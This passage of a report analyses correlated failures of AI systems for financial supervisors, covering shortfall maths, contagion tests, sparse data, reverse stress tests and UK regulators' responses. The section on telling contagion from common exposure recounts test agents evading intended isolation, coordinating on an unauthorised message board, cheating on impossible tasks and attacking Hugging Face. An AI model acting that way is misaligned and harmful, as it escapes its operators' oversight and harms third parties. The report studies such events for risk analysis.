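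Mp / (1 − τ) + μ

as the fleet grows. They use M = 1, p = 3%, μ = 0.15 and τ = 95%. The shock then takes up three fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall can't fall below 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than four times the average harm of 0.18. Without the shock it would fall to 0.15.

Using several models lowers this floor, but slowly. The table extends the calculation to a fleet that divides its agents equally among models, each with an independent 3% shock.

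| Models in use | Expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.32 |

Adding a second model to the fleet halves the size of each shock but almost doubles how often the fleet has one, so most of the worst 5% of cases still include a shock.

Nagaraj and Lee also simulate customer-service agents that handle money. A one-factor Gaussian model determines which sessions an attacker disrupts, with an overall disruption rate of 3% and a latent correlation of 0.55. An attack would disrupt 41% of sessions in a 1-in-100 condition, according to the formula for that model. The simulation gives the capital needed per agent at the 99% level, counting only recoverable losses.

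| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 |

The figure keeps falling towards the expected loss of $59 when agents are independent, but when they share a model it stops falling at $782, about five times the figure for the independent fleet. Nagaraj and Lee say that a fleet on one model earns no credit for diversification, but their simulation shows some benefit, because $782 is only about a third of what a single agent needs. Pooling removes the risk specific to each agent and leaves the risk they share. The parameters are illustrative, so the dollar amounts are not estimates for any real fleet.

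Agents that imitate one another can raise the floor. Suppose each agent's harm rises by a fraction λ of the average harm of its peers. This multiplies the fleet's harm by 1 / (1 − λ), the same formula as for a cascade. At λ = 0.6, the floor rises from 0.75 to 1.875.

Imitation can produce a common factor even in a fleet with no shared model. In another of the paper's examples, every agent runs on a different model, but λ rises from 0.1 in normal conditions to 0.6 under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. Average harm then rises from 0.17 to 0.38 across the whole fleet at once, and the expected shortfall stays at 0.29 however many agents there are. Buying models from more suppliers would not help, because the agents already use different models.

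It is uncertain whether real agents behave like this. Nagaraj and Lee cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that gave language models a herding test first run on finance professionals. The models followed their own information in 61% to 97% of cases, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, so they imitated less. But the instructions affected the result, and models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. The example depends entirely on the assumption that AI agents imitate each other more under stress, which nobody has yet tested.

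### Telling contagion from common exposure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission, and about 700 of these joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

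There are signs of both mechanisms. The signs of common exposure are that the agents had similar instructions and used the same internal software service, and that those that began looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that was, by mistake, impossible. The agents also sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work and gave one another assignments, so one agent's behaviour could change another's. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine whose assignments traced back to a single coordinating agent.

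The figure of 700 out of 1,200 can't show how much each mechanism contributed. If some agents would have joined without influence from others, and each agent that joined brought in R more on average, the total is the number of independent starters divided by 1 − R. A total of 700 could therefore come from many independent starters and a low R, or from few starters and a high R.

| Agents that would have joined anyway | Branching number R | Total |
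|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 700 |
| 350 | 0.5 | 700 |
| 140 | 0.8 | 700 |
| 35 | 0.95 | 700 |
| 1 | 0.9986 | 700 |

The best remedy differs from row to row. Cutting off communication would have prevented none of the 700 in the first row and 665 of the 700 in the fourth. METR's evidence makes the first row hard to believe, since the agents achieved things together that they could not have managed alone, but it doesn't show which of the other rows is right.

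The 58% share also covers only the 1,200 agents that had found the board and taken part in it, and these may have been unusually inclined to cheat from the start. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those that attacked were a small percentage of the total.

The range would narrow if the analyst knew when each agent started, first saw the board, read particular messages and joined the attack. If common exposure explains the attack, an agent's decision to join should depend mainly on how long it has struggled with its own task, whatever the others are doing. If contagion explains it, agents should join soon after reading messages about the attack, and sooner when more of the agents whose messages they can read have already joined.

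METR's chart of activity on the board shows many more agents appearing after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. An analyst who fits a Hawkes process with a constant μ in calendar time would mistake such a wave for contagion. To avoid this, the analyst must either let μ rise with each launch or measure time from each agent's own start. METR also had to reconstruct the timestamps, which may contain small errors. Its analysis covers only agents that used the board at some point, so it has no comparison group of agents that never saw a message. Without one, it is hard to estimate how many agents would have attacked on their own.

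Even perfect timing data can't fully establish whether one agent's failure caused another's. Two agents that receive the same impossible task may give up after the same number of hours, and if one started slightly earlier, it will seem to have led the other. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that aggregate data can't separate a common factor, contagion and imitation without strong assumptions, and recommend varying which agents can address one another.

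In such an experiment, an operator would give many groups of agents the same models and tasks in a secure test environment, and randomly choose the groups in which agents can message each other. Suppose 5% of agents misbehave in the isolated groups and 58% in the connected ones. The 5% is the effect of common exposure alone, and R in the connected groups is about 1 − 5/58 = 0.91. The operator has to randomise whole groups because an agent that can read messages may change the behaviour of everyone it writes to. Each group then counts as roughly one observation, so an experiment with 1,200 agents in two large groups would provide far less information than 1,200 independent observations.

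Varying the model tests the other mechanism. If half of the groups run on a different model and misbehave just as often as the rest when isolated, the cause is probably something else that all the groups share, such as the impossible tasks.

Some outages at commercial AI providers come close to an experiment, although operators can't randomise them. If a builder cuts a cable that only provider A uses, and provider B's error rate rises in the next hour as A's customers arrive, the rise is evidence of contagion, because the cut can't have harmed B directly. If both providers go down within the same minute and rent servers from the same company, common exposure is the better explanation, and a log from the server company could confirm it.

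## Data, estimation and stress tests

Even a log detailed enough to separate contagion from common exposure would contain few joint failures. To estimate any of these measures for deployed AI, an analyst needs either far more cases than an ordinary accuracy test requires or a way to find cases where systems fail together.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If all the systems in a pool fail together with probability p on each of n independent cases, the chance of seeing no joint failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. An analyst who sees none can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The largest remaining p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

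Chen's corrected mathematics test had no joint failures in 330 questions, so the upper limit on the joint failure rate is 3/330, or about 0.9%. The 67 models gave 22,110 graded answers, but these amount to only 330 observations of the pool as a whole.

| Rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is a joint failure | Cases needed if one is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
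| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

If each case is a day, 30,000 cases take 82 years to collect. Measuring a rate takes more cases than ruling one out. To estimate a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error one-tenth the size of the rate, an analyst needs about 100 joint failures, which requires about a million cases.

The cases also have to be independent. A tester can produce 30,000 questions by rewording 300 originals 100 times each. But if the systems fail either on every version of a question or on none, the test contains only 300 independent cases, and finding no joint failure rules out only joint failure rates above 1%.

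### Sampling inside the rare condition

Suppose a rare condition, such as a request in a particular language, covers one case in 1,000, and on average 60% of the pool fails in it. A test on 5,000 ordinary cases will include about five from this condition, so the 95% margin of error on the 60% can be as large as 43 percentage points. Drawing 300 cases from the condition itself reduces the margin to at most 5.5 points. The margins are this large only if the systems all fail or all succeed on each case. If their failures are partly independent, averaging over the pool makes both margins smaller.

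Suppose the systems do fail as a block, with the whole pool failing on 60% of the condition's cases. If the condition covers one case in 1,000, it adds 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.06% to the overall all-fail rate. Sampling error in the 60% estimate widens this only to between 0.054% and 0.066%. But if the analyst knows only that the condition covers between one case in 3,000 and one in 300, the contribution could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.2%, which makes the condition's frequency the main unknown.

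The frequency of some conditions is easy to measure because nobody has to grade any answers. For example, a provider can count the requests it receives in each language, and 100,000 requests are enough to estimate a frequency of one in 1,000 to within about 20%. It is much harder to estimate the frequency of conditions that hit a whole city or market at once. If a citywide blackout has happened once in 20 years of records, the true frequency could be once in four years or once in nearly 800 years.

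This kind of sampling also covers only conditions that somebody has thought of. If the 5,000 ordinary cases contain no joint failure outside the known condition, the rate there could still be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three, which is as much as the known condition contributes. The 300 cases have to resemble the condition as it occurs in use. For example, questions a tester machine-translates from English may be easier or harder than the ones speakers of the language ask.

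### Changing models and unknown users

Estimates go out of date quickly. If ten systems each get a new model twice a year, at different times, one of them changes about every 18 days. A given pair stays the same for only three months on average. Even if the pair has no joint failure in 90 days, that record is still consistent with a joint failure rate of about 3% per day, or about twelve days a year.

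Users may not know when a model has changed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among officials and firms about how little firms know of suppliers' update schedules and changes in performance. Suppliers often introduce updates at short notice, which members identified as a possible source of correlated risk.

An operator can replay stored requests through a new model but has no way to do the same with past outages. But dependence from shared servers or networks probably changes more slowly than dependence between models, so old outage records may stay useful after providers replace the models.

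Dependence between banks changes too, but economists have much longer records of it. *A Market-Based Approach to Reverse Stress Testing the Financial System* (Ojea-Ferreiro, 2025), a Bank of Canada staff working paper, uses 1,227 weeks of share prices for 152 financial institutions in Canada, the United States, Western Europe and Japan. Its model lets the dependence vary from week to week. The median Canadian institution's correlation with the factor it shares with other Canadian institutions ranged from 40% to 70%. Thirteen of the 152 institutions failed, merged or needed a rescue during that period. The model can continue with the remaining ones, whereas a pool of AI systems could lose all its members in two years.

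The mix of questions in a benchmark rarely matches the mix in use. Suppose two systems fail together on 2% of arithmetic questions and 20% of tax questions. A test with equal numbers of each gives a joint failure rate of 11%. At a tax office where nine questions in ten are about tax, the rate would be about 18%. An analyst can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if the operator discloses the mix of questions people ask.

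Information about who uses which model is also incomplete. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's, so the share using both could be anywhere from 33% to 57%. A firm that uses both may keep one as a fallback, or may need both for different tasks, in which case it is exposed to failures at either.

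British supervisors ask firms directly about their suppliers. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms listed. The top three had 44% in the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The comparison is only rough. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and most of the detailed results come from 105 firms.

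A share of relationships is also a poor measure of exposure, because a model that drafts emails counts as much as one that blocks suspicious payments. The survey does ask firms which of their AI systems are highly material. Outside suppliers provided 53% of those, compared with 39% of all systems. But a "high" rating doesn't give the amount of money at risk, which is needed to calculate an expected shortfall in pounds.

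Better data might be easier to collect than it seems, because detailed returns from a few large firms would cover most of the highly material systems. Ten of the 196 respondents accounted for 62% of these systems, according to Lewis Silkin.

### Four sources of data

Analysts could draw on four kinds of record, each with a different gap.

| Source | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results, question by question | The same cases for every system | Outages, and the mix of requests in real use |
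| Outage logs | Real events with start and end times | Wrong answers delivered on time |
| Incident reports | Causes | The number of cases without an incident |
| Insurance claims | Losses in money | Uninsured losses |

No published study appears to measure how often several providers of large language models are down at the same time, although the data would be fairly easy to collect. An analyst could send each provider a short request every minute and record which ones answer. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both will be down for about 13 minutes a year. Four hours of shared downtime would be about 18 times as much. But if all four hours came from a single incident, the analyst has observed only one joint outage and can't tell from a year's data whether to expect another next year or in twenty years.

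Such a test would also miss silent failures, in which the server returns the code for a successful request but the content is corrupted. These may matter most, since *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that use several providers, concludes that the most dangerous failures are overwhelmingly silent. It also describes "retry storms", in which software that switches between providers sends repeated requests when one of them fails, so a fallback can itself cause contagion.

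*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a model that scores loan applications. The scores become less and less accurate as the lender moves into a new group of customers, but every application still gets a score on time, so the lender's monitoring reports a healthy service throughout. To detect the problem, the lender has to check the scores' accuracy and decide in advance how inaccurate they may become before the service counts as failed.

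Incident reports can explain causes of failure that do not appear in the first two sources. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and found that most reliability problems came from the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment rather than from flaws in the models. If this is also true of large commercial systems, a shared software component may cause more joint failures than a shared model, and a benchmark would not reveal this. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examines failures from the provider's side, comparing incidents in generative AI services with those in other cloud services.

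But the 705 reports do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many times the software worked. Users also report only what they notice, so a single faulty update could produce 200 reports or none. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. Near-misses would be particularly useful because they are the AI records most like the daily movements of a bank's share price.

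Of the four sources, only insurance claims routinely record how much money a failure cost. Claims arrive late and omit losses that fall below the deductible or that the policy excludes. An insurer also has to know which model each customer was using. Otherwise, 500 claims from one faulty update will look like 500 separate accidents, and the insurer will underestimate how much it could lose at once. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work in insurance, estimated their correlations from tests of models rather than from claims.

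All four sources would be more useful if every record included the time, the provider and the exact version of the model. An analyst could then check whether a weakness found in a benchmark later turned up in incident reports and claims.

### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

With so few records, a supervisor can instead run a *stress test*, which means choosing a scenario and working out what would happen in it. A bank supervisor might assume that house prices fall by 30% and unemployment doubles, and then calculate each bank's losses. The result does not depend on how likely the scenario is, so the test is useful even when that probability is unknown. But it covers only the scenarios that the supervisor chooses.

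A *reverse stress test* begins with the bad outcome and searches for the conditions that would produce it. Ojea-Ferreiro applies the idea to one country's financial system and to shocks from abroad. In terms of losses (the paper uses returns), the method looks for thresholds v<sub>1</sub>, …, v<sub>n</sub> that give the largest value of

E[L<sub>home</sub> | L<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub> ≥ v<sub>n</sub>],

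subject to

Pr{L<sub>1</sub> ≥ v<sub>1</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub> ≥ v<sub>n</sub>} ≥ α.

L<sub>home</sub> is the loss of the domestic system and L<sub>1</sub> to L<sub>n</sub> are the losses of foreign institutions. The second line requires the scenario to have a probability of at least α, for instance 5%. Without this requirement, the search would move towards ever rarer disasters. An institution's threshold can be so low that it excludes nothing, which removes the institution from the scenario.

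Ojea-Ferreiro illustrates this with two foreign firms. The worst average loss at home occurs when one firm is in its worst 5.2% of weeks and the other is anywhere in its worst 70%, so the second firm hardly needs to be in trouble. Marginal expected shortfall, which the method extends, would have set the condition in advance as a bad week for a single index.

The search needs a joint distribution for all 152 institutions. A separate correlation for every pair would require 11,476 parameters. Ojea-Ferreiro instead links each institution to a factor for its region, and the four regional factors to a global one, which requires only 156 parameters. An analyst could model AI systems the same way, with a factor for each developer instead of each region. The search runs inside the fitted model, so it can't find a disaster that the model rules out.

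A second measure in the paper divides each institution's expected shortfall according to which other institutions were in distress at the time. An AI system's losses on its worst days can be divided the same way. In an invented example, a system has 400 days of data, and the worst 5% are 20 days with an average loss of 14.

| Others in distress on the same day | Days | Average loss | Contribution to the 14 |
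|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Systems on the same model only | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Systems on other models only | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Both groups | 4 | 30 | 6 |

Everyone had trouble on four days, which make up a fifth of the bad days but account for 43% of the loss. Switching to another developer's model would probably not have helped on those days. The division depends only on which losses coincide, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

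### A reverse stress test for AI systems

With AI systems, a tester can create many of the stress conditions directly instead of simulating them from a fitted model. Suppose a supervisor oversees 40 banks that use language models to detect fraudulent payments. The supervisor first has to define the outcome to avoid, such as half the banks each missing more than 10% of frauds in the same hour, and then find out which model, version, provider and fallback each bank uses.

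Next comes a list of conditions that could cause trouble, with a frequency for each, taken from logs where possible. The supervisor tests the banks' systems under these conditions and under combinations of them, ignoring any that are rarer than a chosen limit. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Share of hours | Share of banks failing |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic | 10% | 14% |
| Model updated within the past day | 10% | 14% |
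| Heavy traffic and a recent update | 2% | 50% |
| Shared identity-checking service down | 2% | 30% |

With a limit of 2% of hours, the worst scenario is heavy traffic soon after an update. A stress test that tried one condition at a time would have picked the identity-checking service instead. Heavy traffic alone seems fairly harmless, and its 14% already includes hours that also follow an update. With a limit of 5% of hours, the supervisor would miss the dangerous combination, so the search is worth repeating with several limits.

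Twenty conditions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the supervisor can run only a short test of each. The worst result among many short tests overstates that combination's true failure rate. If the true joint failure rate is 10% for all 190 pairs, and each pair gets 30 test cases, the worst pair will typically show a rate of about 27% by chance. The supervisor therefore has to test the worst combinations again on new cases, and 300 cases each would give the precision calculated earlier.

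Someone then has to read the failures, because a faulty answer key can look exactly like a joint failure. To find the cause, the supervisor can repeat the test with one element changed. If the failures disappear when half the banks postpone the update, the shared update is responsible. If they continue, the banks may be overloading a service they all use. Once the banks fix the problem, the search has to start again, because a different combination is now the worst and the next model update may create new ones.

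Running these tests on live systems could disrupt payments, so the supervisor would run most of them on copies. But the copies may not share servers and networks as the real systems do, so the tests are better at finding weaknesses in models than in infrastructure.

### Supervisors and shared suppliers

British supervisors have moved towards tests of joint failure, partly under pressure from Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system. According to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had told the MPs that such a test of financial markets would be valuable. During the inquiry, an outage at Amazon's cloud business took Lloyds Banking Group and several other companies offline.

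The committee also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as *critical third parties* by the end of 2026. Designation lets financial regulators oversee a supplier whose failure could threaten financial stability. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the committee had criticised the Treasury for not committing to that deadline.

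In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see". She wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with other countries' authorities to simulate when AI trading agents would start to behave alike and so worsen a market fall. She wrote that the evidence did not suggest financial firms were yet using advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk, but she expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

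By July the emphasis had shifted to joint failure. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), wrote to the committee that system-wide cyber stress tests would probably need to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at many firms and to correlated disruption among technology suppliers. His reasons were that advanced AI could let attackers find and exploit a flaw in shared software faster, and that it could produce so many warnings about flaws that firms would make mistakes in the rush to fix them. Those mistakes could cause joint failures without any attack. Bailey expected the Treasury to designate the first critical third parties within days.

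In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee concluded that AI was deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. In February, members of the Bank's AI Consortium thought that failures could be correlated within and between firms even where the underlying models differed, because of speed, autonomy and shared dependencies. A supervisor who only counts how many firms use each model would miss these joint failures.

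Shelby notes that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries and others, has reached similar conclusions about concentration among AI suppliers. In June 2026 the Board opened a consultation on twelve sound practices for adopting AI. Bailey, who also chairs the Board, reports that one of these practices covers cyber risk and draws on early lessons from the newest models.

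So far, British supervisors mostly collect data on firms' dependence on suppliers. The 2026 survey covers who supplies each firm, how critical each supplier is and how easily the firm could replace it. Many firms described cloud suppliers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one, according to Lewis Silkin. 24% relied on a deep technical understanding of the AI systems they buy, compared with 77% for those they build. These answers help a supervisor choose stress-test scenarios, but estimating a copula or a CoVaR would require failure records from many firms over the same period. Neither Breeden's letter nor Bailey's proposes a statistic for joint failure.

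### The dispute over a single number

Economists disagree about whether regulators should base bank taxes on systemic-risk measures. The objections are stronger for AI systems because the data are much worse.

One objection is that a published estimate can seem more precise than it is, because readers tend to remember the number and forget the range. If a supervisor publishes an all-fail rate of 0.06% for the rare condition described earlier, that figure doesn't show the tenfold uncertainty about how often the condition occurs. The choice of model can matter even more, as with the 1,200-fold difference between the two pools of 20 systems.

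Developers and firms could also game these measures. A developer could train its model on the published test questions. A bank could lower the all-fail rate of its pool to zero by adding one excellent model that never handles a payment. Firms could buy the same models through resellers, which would lower the reported share of the three largest suppliers without changing which models the firms use.

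A supervisor with enough staff to examine only five of fifty suppliers has to rank them. Without an estimate of joint failure, the supervisor would probably rank them by size or recent headlines. Size can be badly misleading, as in the DebtRank example, where the smallest system did the most damage.

Ranking also requires much less precision than measuring. A supervisor might estimate the chance of a joint failure next year at 1% to 10% for one supplier's customers and 0.01% to 0.1% for another's. Each estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, but the order is clear. If the ranges overlap, the supervisor can treat the two suppliers as tied.

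Shelby proposes ranking AI dependencies without using probabilities. A firm sorts its dependencies by how critical they are and how easily it could replace them, then separately considers how much it relies on each provider. This avoids false precision and needs only information that firms can collect now. But the ranking doesn't account for whether suppliers fail together, so a firm could choose a fallback that always fails when its main supplier does.

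The case for a number is therefore good when supervisors use it to decide what to examine first. A mistake there wastes an inspection, and they can correct it in the next round. The case is much weaker if the number becomes a pass mark that lets a bank go without a fallback, since the estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude and the bank would have a strong reason to game it. Secret test cases and new scenarios each year would make gaming harder, but would also make it harder to tell whether a change in the result came from the systems or from the test.
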